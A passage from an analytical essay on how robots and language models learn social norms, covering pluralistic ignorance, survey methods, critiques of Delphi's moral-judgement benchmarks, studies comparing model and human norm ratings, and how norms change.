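The best-known evidence comes from four studies at Princeton University, reported in 1993 by the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller. The studies measured how comfortable students felt with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought other students were. Students tended to rate themselves as less comfortable than both the average student and their own friends. As a group they had to be wrong, because the average student's comfort is the average of what they all feel. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) point out in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* that students also overestimated how uniform the support for drinking was. A student with doubts would therefore have thought that almost nobody shared them.

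An earlier survey by Wesley Perkins and Alan Berkowitz indicates the size of the error. They showed students five statements about drinking and asked which best matched their own view and which best matched the general attitude on campus. Almost two thirds chose as their own view the moderate statement that getting drunk occasionally was fine if it did not interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20 per cent chose either of the two more permissive statements as their own view, but over 60 per cent thought one of those two best matched the general attitude.

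Mistakes like this can change what people privately think. In one of Prentice and Miller's studies, the men's attitudes moved over a semester towards the norm they wrongly attributed to everyone else, though the women's did not. In another, men and women who believed they were out of step with the average student showed signs of alienation from the university. A designer who surveyed the men late in the semester would have found more sincere support for drinking than at the start, partly because the men had misjudged each other's views.

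In the 1970s the sociologist Hubert O'Gorman studied white Americans' estimates of how many other whites supported strict racial segregation. Only a minority did, but white Americans tended to overestimate the number, often by a factor of two or more. Segregationists and tolerant people both made this error. Segregation is the critics' main example of a harmful norm with majority support, but O'Gorman's finding suggests that by the 1970s it owed some of its strength to the mistaken belief that most whites still supported it.

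More recent research finds a similar error about diversity. Most Americans support it but think that their fellow citizens do not. Isenberg and Brauer (2024) suggest that the news media may contribute to this error by often reporting acts of discrimination but rarely reporting how many people support diversity. If so, a robot that gets its norms from a language model could make the same error before it meets anyone, because such models learn partly from news reports.

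### Two offices that look the same

In a hypothetical case, two offices each have 100 staff and a norm of answering work messages in the evening. A robot assistant spends a year in each, recording what people do and what they say in front of one another.

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Answer messages in the evening | 95 | 95 |
| Approve of the norm in public | 90 | 90 |
| Approve of the norm in private | 90 | 30 |

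In the second office, at least 60 of the 90 people who praise the norm do not mean it. But the robot has access only to the first two rows, which are identical. By Bayes' rule, its odds on being in the first office rather than the second are

P(first | data) / P(second | data) = [P(data | first) / P(data | second)] × [P(first) / P(second)]

The data are equally likely in both offices, so the first fraction on the right equals 1 and the odds do not change. Another year of observation would not change them either.

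In real offices, people usually give some sign that they follow a norm without endorsing it. Someone groans when her phone buzzes, or stops replying while the manager is on holiday, and a robot that detected these signs could learn from them. However, people who hide their opinions from colleagues have good reason to hide them from a robot that records what it sees and reports to the company.

Evening replies meet Malle's definition of a norm in both offices and can meet Bicchieri's, so strictly speaking the robot in the second office has not misidentified the norm. Brennan and his co-authors might disagree about the second office, because they require people to know of each other's attitudes, and nobody there can know that most of her colleagues approve when most of them don't. A designer would be mistaken to read the robot's record of the norm as a record of what the staff want.

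Malle and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. In their 2019 requirements for norm competence, they cited Prentice and Miller and conceded that a person's belief about a norm's prevalence is not necessarily accurate, but added that it will often rest on reasonably representative data about behaviour. That assumption is fair for prevalence, and it holds in the second office, where someone who thinks that nearly all her colleagues answer messages in the evening is right. But she overestimates how many of them approve because she has seen so much compliance, and more representative data about behaviour would only make her more confident in that estimate.

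The same paper recommends that designers give the robot a starting estimate of prevalence, which it can update by watching people and by asking about their "norm perceptions and practices". People in both offices would truthfully reply that they follow the norm and that it seems popular. The designers also need to ask whether each person personally approves of the norm, in a way that lets her answer safely.

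### Asking in private

The designer can quickly tell the two offices apart from honest answers to that question. A member of the first office is three times as likely as a member of the second to say "I approve" (0.9 against 0.3), and a member of the second is seven times as likely to say "I disapprove" (0.7 against 0.1). If the designer initially thinks the two offices equally likely, and five people picked at random fill in anonymous slips, three disapproving and two approving, the odds in favour of the second office become 7³ / 3², or about 38 to 1.

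People may not be honest even in a survey. Berinsky used data from the American National Elections Study to argue that opinion polls overstated support for school integration. The same methods predicted New York's racially charged 1989 mayoral election better than the raw figures from polls taken in the final weeks. The Society Pages raises a similar doubt about student drinking and drug use, suggesting that students may under-report their own habits and have a more accurate idea of everyone else's.

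This is a serious difficulty for the classic studies, which compare what people say about themselves with what they say about others. If some white respondents in O'Gorman's sources hid their support for segregation, then respondents overestimated other whites' support by less than it appeared. Such concealment would also weaken the remedy. If half of the 70 people who dislike evening messages still claimed to approve, the survey would put approval at 65 per cent, and the designer might think the norm was moderately popular.

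Survey researchers have a way of reassuring people who distrust a promise of anonymity. Each person secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads she writes "I approve", whatever she thinks, and if it lands tails she writes the truth. Nobody can then tell from a slip that says "I approve" what its writer believes, but the total still reveals the proportion *p* who approve:

share writing "I approve" = 0.5 + 0.5 × p

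The expected share is 0.95 in the first office and 0.65 in the second, so the designer can recover the approval rates of 90 and 30 per cent. With 70 dissenters tossing coins, luck would typically shift the second estimate by about eight percentage points, far too little for the designer to mistake one office for the other.

It also helps to ask people how many of their colleagues they think approve. If 30 per cent approve and most people guess 90, that mistake helps sustain the norm. If they guess 30, they know the norm is unpopular, and something else must sustain it, such as fear of the manager. Designers should record both a person's own attitude and the attitude they attribute to others, not just the difference. *I Want to but I Won't*, a study of paternity leave in Japan, notes that researchers often subtract the first from the second, which gives different cases the same score. On a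 six-point scale, a man who is strongly positive about leave (6) and thinks others are slightly positive (4) scores the same as one who is slightly negative (3) and thinks others are strongly negative (1), even though only the second man thinks his colleagues oppose leave.

Research on climate change suggests that a company could not replace the private questions with a standard correction to people's estimates, because the errors differ between countries. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (2025) compared actual and estimated opinion in 11 countries. In seven, people underestimated how many of their compatriots thought climate change was mainly caused by humans, by as much as 12.3 percentage points in Brazil. In the other four they overestimated it, by 17.3 points in China. Choosing well-educated informants may not help either. In *Americans experience a false social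 reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (2022), Sparkman, Geiger and Weber reported that every demographic group they assessed underestimated support by at least 20 per cent. People with doctorates were 27 per cent off, and people without a high-school diploma were 28 per cent off.

Private disapproval is a reason to review a norm, but it is not enough to show that the robot should drop it. Nurses might dislike having a second person check every dose of a dangerous drug, and 70 per cent of them might vote against it anonymously, but a robot that stopped expecting the check could kill someone. The critics sometimes write as if people should abandon any norm they dislike. This is plausible for evening messages, which mostly affect the people who dislike them, but not for rules that protect patients.

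Publishing the answers can change the norm. Schroeder and Prentice tested this at Princeton, where 452 first-year students attended discussions about alcohol soon after they arrived. The researchers randomly assigned some students to see the evidence that students misjudge each other's comfort with drinking and talk about why, and the others to discuss how to make responsible decisions. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking significantly less than the second.

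Schroeder and Prentice considered two explanations. Students might have come to believe that the norm prescribed less drinking, or they might have felt less pressure to obey it. Further results favoured the second, which in a robot's terms would be a fall in the norm's deontic force. The evidence is limited because the students reported their own drinking, only some of them completed the follow-up, and the university would not allow a group with no discussion. But it fits with later work on diversity. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *What If Most Americans Are Pro-Diversity After All?* (2025), people who learned real polling figures during a game of two truths and a lie became more favourable to diversity and inclusion. A company that surveys its staff before installing a robot would therefore do well to publish the totals first and then check the norm again.

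### The robot as false evidence

The critics also argue that when a robot follows an unpopular norm, people may take its behaviour as proof that the norm is popular. In the second office, the robot answers messages at ten at night and reminds others to do the same. A clerk who hates this may assume that the company asked people what they wanted, and conclude that she is unusual. The critics add that such a robot could make dissenters feel more alienated from colleagues who in fact agree with them.

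Some unpopular norms do more harm than the one about evening messages. Bicchieri describes communities where parents beat their children partly because they fear that others will think them weak or uncaring, although most parents privately object. A childcare robot that repeated the local view of discipline would be telling each family that the other parents approve of these beatings.

The critics offer no experiment on whether people treat a robot's compliance as evidence of human opinion, but a model of human groups shows what the answer might depend on. Lütz and Wardil (2024), in *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance*, give each person a private inclination, such as wanting to ask a question after a difficult lecture, and a public behaviour. Everyone starts out silent, so those who want to ask assume that they are the only ones. People then take turns either to act on their own inclination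 or to copy the group. Someone who copies speaks up with probability

p₁ = (n₁ / G)^(1 − γ)

where G is the size of the group, n₁ is the number who have already spoken, and γ, which is above 0 and at most 1, sets how strongly a few speakers influence the rest. While nobody has spoken, the probability is normally zero. In a group of 20, the first speaker raises it to 22 per cent if γ is 0.5, and to 74 per cent if γ is 0.9.

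If a robot joins this group, counts as a member and stays silent, it makes almost no difference. With γ at 0.5 and a single human speaker, the probability is still 22 per cent. Twenty silent robots would reduce it to 16 per cent, while one robot that spoke up alongside the human would raise it to 31 per cent. So if people do treat robots as members, the critics' worry is much stronger for a building full of identical robots than for a single one, and a robot could also reduce pluralistic ignorance by mentioning doubts that people had expressed anonymously. These figures come from an abstract model, and nobody has measured γ in an office.

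The model also shows why agreement between people's private and public views can be a misleading measure of success. When its members copy each other too much, pluralistic ignorance disappears, but only because everyone ends up silent and no longer wants to speak.

### Simulated dissenters

Companies may be tempted to simulate their staff with language models instead of questioning them. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) tested whether simulated groups show pluralistic ignorance. The study used 100 scenarios about topics such as office attendance, student drinking and climate policy, and ran each one on eight models. Each scenario had 20 agents, all running on the same model. Sixteen were instructed to hold a private objection to a norm or policy, and the other four to sincerely believe in it. Each agent first stated its view in private, and then the group held two rounds of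 discussion, with eight randomly chosen speakers in each.

A program scored the public statements by looking for words such as "harmful" or "reasonable". It counted an objecting agent as conforming if its statements were supportive or neutral. Average conformity ranged from 64 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 94 per cent for Kimi-K2.7.

YS then added an open dissenter, who admitted to serious concerns and asked whether anyone else felt the same. Two more rounds followed. YS counted a rise in opposition of more than 30 percentage points as a cascade. Cascades occurred in 48 per cent of scenarios with GPT-4o, but in no more than 26 per cent with any other model. YS also tried two stronger messages on four of the models.

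| What the dissenter said | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Kimi-K2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I have serious concerns" | 14% | 48% | 9% | 0% |
| Several people share my concerns | 10% | 64% | 47% | 0% |
| An anonymous poll found 80% opposed | 8% | 25% | 36% | 0% |

The poll gave the agents the true figure but worked less well than a vague remark about other people's concerns, and nothing worked with Kimi-K2.7.

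The agents' instructions described the norm as popular and told the objectors to fit in, which could explain the conformity. When YS removed both instructions, conformity fell to between 52 and 92 per cent, so the instructions do not fully explain it. YS concluded that conformity emerges from the interaction. However, the study counts an agent as conforming if it makes a polite, non-committal remark, and language models make many such remarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro's conformity also rose from 79 to 97 per cent when YS removed only the description of the norm as popular, which fits poorly with the idea that agents conform because they think the others support the norm.

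The study also asked agents from three of the models to estimate, in private, what share of the group was opposed. The true figure was 80 per cent, and the average estimates were 66 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 49 per cent for GPT-4o and 42 per cent for Kimi-K2.7. The Kimi average cannot be right as reported, because only 0.1 per cent of the Kimi agents supposedly gave an estimate below 50 per cent, so their average could not have been much below 50.

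These simulations don't measure how people behave, and no human groups took part for comparison. The agents had no opinions except those in their instructions and no colleagues to face the next day. YS warns that such simulations may make norms look more stable than they are in human societies, where open dissent has sometimes brought rapid change. A company that relied on simulated staff could conclude that an unpopular norm was secure when a single complaint would have ended it. The findings apply more directly to robots that run on language models. A designer who tells such a robot to object to unsafe practices should check that it still does so when everyone in the room seems content.

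### Paths of least resistance

Sometimes members of a group openly agree that a norm is wrong but follow it anyway. The critics explain this with a metaphor from the sociologist Allan Johnson, who compared such norms to paths of least resistance. A person crossing a familiar city takes the route she knows, even if she suspects there is a better one, because looking for it takes effort. An anonymous questionnaire would add little in such cases, since people already say openly what they think of the norm.

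The critics' main case is the treatment of women in charge. People expect leaders to be assertive and dominant but women to be deferential and compassionate, so a female leader seems to violate one expectation if she gives orders and the other if she doesn't. Women often receive worse evaluations than men for leading in the same way. In the critics' example, nearly everyone at a company says that this is unfair, but staff still listen less carefully to female managers and disparage them when they are out of the room.

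A robot that learned from how staff at this company behave would learn the habit. Suppose staff deal with 80 per cent of male managers' requests on the same day, but only 60 per cent of female managers' requests. A robot that inferred its priorities from records of this work would put the women's requests lower in the queue. Its designers might never notice, because nobody had asked for such a rule or would defend it.

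Evidence of this problem is available, unlike in the second office, where only people's private opinions differed from what they said and did in public. Here the stated value contradicts the records, so a company can look for the contradiction before the robot starts work. It could give the robot the same request twice, once from a manager called Daniel and once from a manager called Diana, and see whether the robot's plan changes. If the robot stores its norms as explicit rules, an engineer can also search for rules whose context includes a person's sex.

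Staff can also pass on a habit when a designer asks for their advice. Nass and Moon reported in 2000 that people tend to find male-coded voices more authoritative than female-coded ones and more deserving of attention. The critics imagine staff who therefore recommend a masculine voice for a robot that gives instructions and a feminine one for a robot that looks after people. These staff may believe in equality and think they are just choosing what sounds natural. But colleagues who hear the robots every day will get the impression that the company thinks men are better suited to lead.

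The staff's choice has some merit. If people pay more attention to a masculine voice, a robot that uses one to direct an evacuation might get them out of the building sooner. That would be a strong reason to use the voice in an emergency, provided that the effect is large and a louder or clearer message would not work as well, but it is a weak reason to use it for telling people that a meeting has moved.

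The company could instead break the norm on purpose, by giving the robot that issues instructions a feminine voice or having it remind staff to treat male and female leaders with equal respect. The critics expect some people to resent this and complain about the robot without seeing that their complaint conflicts with their own principles. If the critics are right, a robot that learns from approval and disapproval will get more complaints when it gives orders in a feminine voice, so it will learn to use a masculine one, and the norm will return without anyone having chosen it. To prevent this, the designers would have to set the voice themselves and not let users' reactions change it.

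They would also need to know which complaints are about the voice and which are about the robot being annoying. A company could find out by having the robot give identical instructions in the two voices, chosen at random, and comparing how quickly people act and how they rate the robot. If staff call the robot bossy only when it sounds like a woman, changing its wording will not solve the problem.

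## What agreement with human judgements measures

To test whether a machine has learned a community's norms, researchers usually ask people to label described actions as acceptable or unacceptable, or to rate them on a scale. They then give the machine the same descriptions and count how often its answers match people's. Frazier and colleagues, for example, compared their classifier's labels with those of the cartoonists behind *Goofus & Gallant*.

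The method is inexpensive and produces a single number for comparing systems, but that number can't be more reliable than the labels. If office workers call evening messages acceptable because they wrongly believe their colleagues approve, the machine gets credit for giving the same answer.

### Delphi and the Commonsense Norm Bank

The best-known system tested this way is Delphi, a program that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington put online in 2021. A user typed in a situation and Delphi returned a short judgement. It labelled "killing a bear" wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. The public sent it more than four million queries.

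Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which has 1,670,620 items drawn from five existing datasets. About 87 per cent of the items come from Social Chemistry. Its makers took situations from an advice column, a set of short stories and two Reddit forums, including one where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, then wrote rules of thumb such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am". The other datasets contributed short moral stories, simple ethical scenarios, social media posts that might be offensive, and pairs of actions to compare.

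The Norm Bank contains far fewer separate opinions than items, since Social Chemistry has only about 292,000 rules of thumb. Jiang and colleagues turned statements into questions, added details of the situation and varied the grammar. They also reversed many rules, to train Delphi to accept the statement that it is kind to protect people's feelings and reject the statement that it is rude. These changes made Delphi less sensitive to wording but did not add the opinions of any more people.

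Delphi began as T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter language model, which other researchers had further trained on common-sense questions. Jiang and colleagues then trained it on the Norm Bank for about 72 hours.

Jiang and colleagues had two reasons for using examples instead of principles. Machines of the time could not reliably apply abstract principles to complicated situations, and people have never agreed on which principles are right, so scientists who chose among them would be imposing their own values. They found a precedent in the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that a theorist could collect many people's judgements about particular cases and look for common patterns in them.

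### What 92.8 per cent refers to

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi judged correctly on 92.8 per cent of items it had not seen in training. They measured correctness in several ways and compared Delphi with GPT-3, a general-purpose language model of the time.

| Test | Delphi | GPT-3, shown 30 examples | Always giving the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label an action good, discretionary or bad | 80.4% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
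| The same, with good and discretionary merged | 93.5% | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| Agree or disagree with a moral statement | 98.0% | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Crowdworkers accept the worded judgement of an action | 91.2% | 83.9% | – |
| Crowdworkers accept the worded reply to a statement | 94.3% | 81.6% | – |

Delphi's label was wrong for about one action in five, mostly because it confused good actions with discretionary ones, which are up to the person. Jiang and colleagues merged the two categories because the boundary is often unclear. Eating an apple, for example, could reasonably go in either. The difference can matter more for a robot with social duties. People on a ward may be glad if a visitor brings flowers, but a robot that mistook this for a norm might remind visitors who came without flowers to bring some.

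The figure of 92.8 per cent matches the average of the last two rows. For each of those tests, three crowdworkers judged whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible, and the majority decided. So the headline figure is the share of Delphi's answers that at least two of the three crowdworkers found plausible.

Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi's score with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3. That figure matches GPT-3's average score when it chose labels without having seen any examples. When GPT-3 was given 30 examples and crowdworkers judged its wording, it averaged 82.8 per cent. On this closer comparison, Delphi led by 10 percentage points instead of nearly 33.

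### Errors that barely change the score

Jiang and colleagues list many of Delphi's failures themselves. Delphi rated practising the drums as okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It also rated torturing a cat as okay "if others don't see it", and genocide as okay "if it creates jobs". An accuracy score counts each of these as one wrong answer. On a test of 1,000 questions, a program whose only mistake was to approve of genocide would score 99.9 per cent, the same as one whose only mistake was about the drums.

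Some errors don't affect the score. Delphi called it normal to eat with the left hand in India, where many people consider this unclean. The judgements used for scoring came mostly from American crowdworkers, who would seldom have noticed a mistake like that.

Jiang and colleagues needed a different test to look for prejudice. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3 per cent of the statements (about 105), and about 6 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or social class. The overall figure fell to 0.2 per cent when the statements said that people *should have* each right. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the original wording led Delphi to describe the world as it is.

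They then trained an improved version, Delphi+, on 78,131 additional queries from the public, many of them about gender, race and other identities, with crowdworkers correcting the answers. Delphi+ disagreed with 0.68 per cent of the original statements about rights, roughly half as many as Delphi. Yet its accuracy at labelling actions in the Norm Bank was almost the same, at 80.2 per cent compared with Delphi's 80.4. Agreement with the Norm Bank would therefore have given a designer no reason to choose the less prejudiced version.

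### Whether there is a correct answer to match

Talat, Blix and colleagues argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022) that higher accuracy would not make a program like Delphi acceptable. They criticised the first version of the Delphi paper for almost exclusively representing the views of computer scientists. Jiang and colleagues answered some common criticisms in a revised version the following year, with the philosopher Regina Rini as an additional author.

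Talat and colleagues consider the task itself ill-conceived. They recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was very close to the truth. They say that moral questions, unlike the weight of an ox, have no answer that anyone can check, so it is a mistake to treat the average opinion as correct.

Jiang and colleagues try to avoid the question of whether moral truths exist. If they do, refining common judgements may lead towards them, and if they do not, the method still gives a picture of the moral common sense that many people share. The ox shows what is doubtful about the first possibility. Averaging cancels errors that go in different directions. If 100 people's guesses are typically wrong by 50 kg, independently of each other, the average is typically wrong by

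50 / √100 = 5 kg

But if the animal's thick coat makes everybody guess 30 kg too high, the average will be about 30 kg too high however many people take part. A shared prejudice skews the average judgement in the same way. Talat and colleagues give the example of hostility to Roma people, which most of the population holds in some parts of Europe.

Their objection is much weaker against a claim about social norms. What people on a ward expect of each other is a fact about those people, and their answers are good evidence of it. A program that predicts the answers gets something right about those expectations, even if they are foolish. The objection is stronger against Delphi because Jiang and colleagues called what it learned morality.

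Talat and colleagues also object that many of the judgements aren't moral. Delphi's answer was "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy. Its answer was "You shouldn't" for both pregnant women and Mormons drinking coffee, although the reason is medical in one case and religious in the other. Jiang and colleagues kept the soy milk example in their revised paper to show how well Delphi responds to context. A robot that prepares breakfast should take allergies into account, but a single score for moral judgement that includes such cases partly measures knowledge of nutrition, and a reader can't tell how much.

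The items also leave out most of the situation. Talat and colleagues point out that "Should I do my homework?" could be about what the speaker wants, what would help her reach her goals or what the rules require, and only the last might be an ethical question. They also cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. So a label that everyone accepts for a sentence may still be wrong for the situation it describes.

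Jiang and colleagues had partly allowed for this by training Delphi on situations with added detail. When they tested it on 259 situations whose details they had varied by hand, it was right 88.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the better of two versions of GPT-3. But a person had already chosen which details to mention in those tests, whereas a robot on a ward has to identify them itself.

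### A description that reads as a verdict

The deepest disagreement is about what Delphi's answers mean. Jiang and colleagues call the program descriptive because it models what people believe rather than prescribing how they should behave. Talat and colleagues reply that the answer "It's wrong" is a moral judgement, whatever the program's designers intended. Such an answer ranks actions as better or worse, and it may reinforce the opinions it came from.

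In their revised paper, Jiang and colleagues distinguish "people think abandoning babies is bad" from "abandoning babies is bad", and say that Delphi's outputs are statements of the first kind. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, whose researchers have asked thousands of people about their moral views since 1981 and publish the most common answers without telling anyone what to believe.

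The comparison with surveys helps their critics at least as much. Survey results include percentages and a description of the people questioned, while Delphi's answers simply stated that an action was rude or wrong. This would be easy to change. A program could report that about 80 per cent of a sample of American crowdworkers called an action rude, and a user who disagreed would then know whose judgement she was disagreeing with.

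Changing the wording would not be enough once another program acts on the answers. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues had a language model write stories a sentence at a time. The model proposed five next sentences, Delphi scored how acceptable each was, and the system normally kept the highest-scoring one. Readers rated these stories better for care, fairness and the effects on the characters than stories written without Delphi. This may well be a good use of the program, but the crowdworkers' opinions decided what happened next in the story, and they would also decide what a robot did if it used such scores to choose its actions.

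Disagreement is also harder to deal with in a verdict than in a survey. A survey can report that people are divided, as Talat and colleagues note, but a system of ethics that contains both sides contradicts itself. Jiang and colleagues accept that crowdworkers have different values, that no program can represent every view at once, and that collecting opinions is not enough. Rawls himself decided by 1971 that principles of justice and common judgements should correct each other, and Jiang and colleagues want the same for machine ethics. They present Delphi+ as a first step but admit that its corrections also came from crowdworkers.

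Better principles would not satisfy Talat and colleagues, who hold that ethical views develop through debate and that a person who makes a moral judgement can be asked to defend it. Nobody in particular is responsible for Delphi's judgements, because the crowdworkers did not know what the program would say from their labels, and the program cannot take responsibility. Talat and colleagues would prefer machines that help people decide, with safety features that need no moral reasoning, such as seat belts. A hospital could partly meet their objection by naming a staff member who has to explain the robot's norms and can change them.

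### How a machine beats the people it learned from

Some researchers now report that language models are better than people at judging what is socially appropriate. Before accepting this, it helps to see how easily the result can arise. Suppose an exam has three questions with two possible answers each, and the answer key is whatever most people say. The majority answer has the support of 90 per cent of people on the first question, 70 per cent on the second and 60 per cent on the third. The average person's score is

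(0.90 + 0.70 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.73

A machine that always gives the majority answer scores 100 per cent. If people's opinions on the three questions are independent, about 38 per cent of people (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6) will match the machine on all three. On an exam with thirty questions in the same proportions, about 6 people in 100,000 would match it on every question.

The machine wins because it is doing something else. The people said what they thought, and the machine said what most people think. It is fairer to ask how well each predicts the answer of a stranger. The machine's answer agrees with a randomly chosen person's 73 per cent of the time. Two randomly chosen people agree on a question with probability

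p² + (1 − p)²

where *p* is the share who hold the majority view. This gives 0.82, 0.58 and 0.52, an average of 64 per cent. So the machine predicts a stranger's opinion better than another person's own opinion does, but by 9 percentage points instead of 27. A person who tried to guess the majority view might do as well as the machine.

The most thorough comparison of this kind is by Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In an earlier survey, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of these from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), giving about 40 ratings per scenario. The researchers asked four language models to estimate the average rating for each scenario.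 They then compared how far each model's estimates and each participant's own ratings were, on average, from the group's average ratings.

| Model | Average error, in points | Participants it beat | Participants it beat with estimates rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

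Comparing answers with the average rating favours the machine, as comparing them with the majority answer does. If half the participants rate a scenario 9 and half rate it 5, the average is 7 and every participant is 2 points away from it. A machine that answers 7 scores better than all of them, although none of them gave that rating.

Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the models and the people had different tasks. They argue that the comparison is still meaningful because people who rate appropriateness mostly report what they think the shared standard is, not their own preference. This is plausible for singing in a lift, but they support it partly with research on pluralistic ignorance, where the perceived standard differs from private preferences. They suggest that future studies also ask people to predict the average, which would settle whether the comparison is meaningful.

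The models' estimates still contain real information about social norms. GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the average ratings, and GPT-5's for 91 per cent. Some of the remaining error is probably noise, because an average of 40 ratings is uncertain by about 0.3 points. A designer who needs a norm base for an American office could get a good first draft from such a model in an afternoon, at far less cost than a survey.

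The draft would need checking, because the average error can be small even when some individual errors are large. People rated reading in church 6.43 on average, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73 and Claude Sonnet 4 about 2.35. Strimling and colleagues think the participants had hymns and scripture in mind, while the models treated reading as a private distraction. All four models also rated mumbling at the cinema too low, perhaps because mumbling is usually a fault, but in a cinema it is more considerate than talking at normal volume.

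Using several models would catch only some of these mistakes. When one model rated a scenario too high or too low, the others tended to do the same, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.60. As with the guesses about the ox with the thick coat, averaging the ratings does not remove the errors they share.

A high score on a test like this shows that a machine's answers match the prevailing opinion in the group that supplied the ratings. It does not show that the opinion is right, and it can hide how many people reject it. The machine with the perfect score in the three-question exam gave one answer that 40 per cent of people thought was wrong.

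### Tests that use video

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can judge what to do from what a person sees, without the description of the situation that written tests provide. It has 1,853 questions about 1,077 first-person videos, and the model must choose the most appropriate action and the best justification for it. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud. Safety is a reason to keep away and cooperation is a reason to help, and the best of the five options is to get to dry ground first.

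People got both right 92.4 per cent of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7 per cent, and choosing the same option for every question would have scored 25.3 per cent. Without the video, Gemini's score fell to 22.1 per cent, so it was not relying on clues in the wording.

Rezaei and colleagues examined the models' reasoning on 100 of the questions and attributed over 70 per cent of the errors to judgements about norms and less than 25 per cent to perception. Among better models, a larger share of the errors came from prioritising the wrong norm. The models came closer to human performance when they only had to pick out every sensible action. On that task, the best model score from video was 62.8 and people scored 85.1, on a scale that measures the overlap between two sets of choices.

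These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap. Still, it is odd that people are so far ahead on this test when the models outscored almost everyone on Strimling and colleagues' test. Video is harder for a model than a short phrase, which probably explains much of the difference, and the answer keys explain some of it too.

Strimling and colleagues included scenarios on which people disagree, and anyone with an unusual opinion scored lower. Rezaei and colleagues wanted questions with agreed answers. Two people checked every answer, the researchers settled any disagreements, and the process discarded 58.3 per cent of the original material. They also removed questions that a model could answer without the video. A question on which people split 60 to 40 would very likely have been removed. The 92.4 per cent score therefore measures how well people do on questions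 with a fairly clear answer, but everyday life on a ward includes many questions without one.

### Judging an action and responding to it

A machine can agree with people that someone has broken a norm and still misjudge what reaction should follow. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compares language models' judgements of norm violations, and of the reactions to them, with people's. Most of the closed models, whose developers keep their inner workings private, rated the appropriateness of situations much as people did, while the open models tended to rate situations as more wrong than people did. Both kinds predicted harsher reactions than people did. The open models overestimated how often onlookers would feel anger by up to 27 per cent, and the closed models overestimated contempt towards strangers and distant acquaintances by up to 18 per cent.

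A robot might agree with the nurses that eight relatives are too many to visit one patient, and so score perfectly on agreement, but then speak to the family more severely than any nurse would. To prevent this, a hospital would have to ask people both whether a situation violates a norm and how they would respond if it does.

Human judgements may also be the wrong standard for a machine, because most of these tests use people's opinions of what other people do, and those opinions do not always carry over to machines. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has to accept. Participants rated how appropriate each of 11 possible divisions was when chosen by either a human or a language model acting for a human. Their ratings were lower overall when the language model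 had made the choice.

The difference was greatest for ungenerous divisions. For these, a randomly chosen rating of the model was lower than a randomly chosen rating of the human more often than it was higher, by about 16 percentage points. For generous divisions, the difference was only about 5 points. A language model that had learned exactly how people rate each other's selfishness would therefore underestimate how much they would object to its own selfishness.

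Finally, these exams grade what a machine says about an action, but a robot also has to act. The planners that Zhao and colleagues tested followed the relevant norm in only about a quarter of trials. A hospital could test for this gap by asking a robot whether it should knock before entering a patient's room, then sending it there with medicine to see whether it knocks. If the robot answered correctly about 95 of 100 norms but followed only 25 of the 100, it would be breaking at least 70 norms that it had answered correctly about.

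## Norms that change, and robots that change them

A robot that agreed perfectly with people's judgements in January 2020 would have been wrong about handshakes by spring. Medical organisations and governments advised people to stop shaking hands because the custom spread COVID-19, and within weeks many Europeans agreed. Critics of norm-compliant robots use cases like this to argue that communities often drop a norm without warning, so a robot that suits its users today may later do things they find inept or even harmful.

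The handshake is an easy case for a robot's designer, who could have deleted the norm the day public bodies announced the change. Most norms fade without an announcement. Over about twenty years, for example, office workers largely stopped expecting one another to wear formal clothes, a change too gradual to date to a particular week.

Training data can also preserve old norms. The critics point out that children's stories written only ten or twenty years ago may contain ideas about parenting that have since gone out of fashion. A robot that relied on the *Goofus & Gallant* prior, for example, would not account for any change in manners since 2017.

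### Offenders and norm entrepreneurs

The critics think that Steve Jobs and Mark Zuckerberg helped to end formal office dress by wearing casual clothes to work. Some sociologists call such people norm entrepreneurs, meaning people who help to change a norm by openly breaking it. An ordinary clerk who dressed like Jobs in the early days would have seemed to misunderstand the rules. Her colleagues' later behaviour determined whether she was an offender or a norm entrepreneur, so a robot could not have found out by observing her more closely.

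It could observe how her colleagues reacted, but this helps less than one might expect. Suppose that 5 in 100 people who openly break a norm go on to change it, and that onlookers react approvingly to 80 per cent of them but to only 20 per cent of ordinary offenders. When a robot sees an approving reaction, the probability that it is watching an entrepreneur is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 0.17

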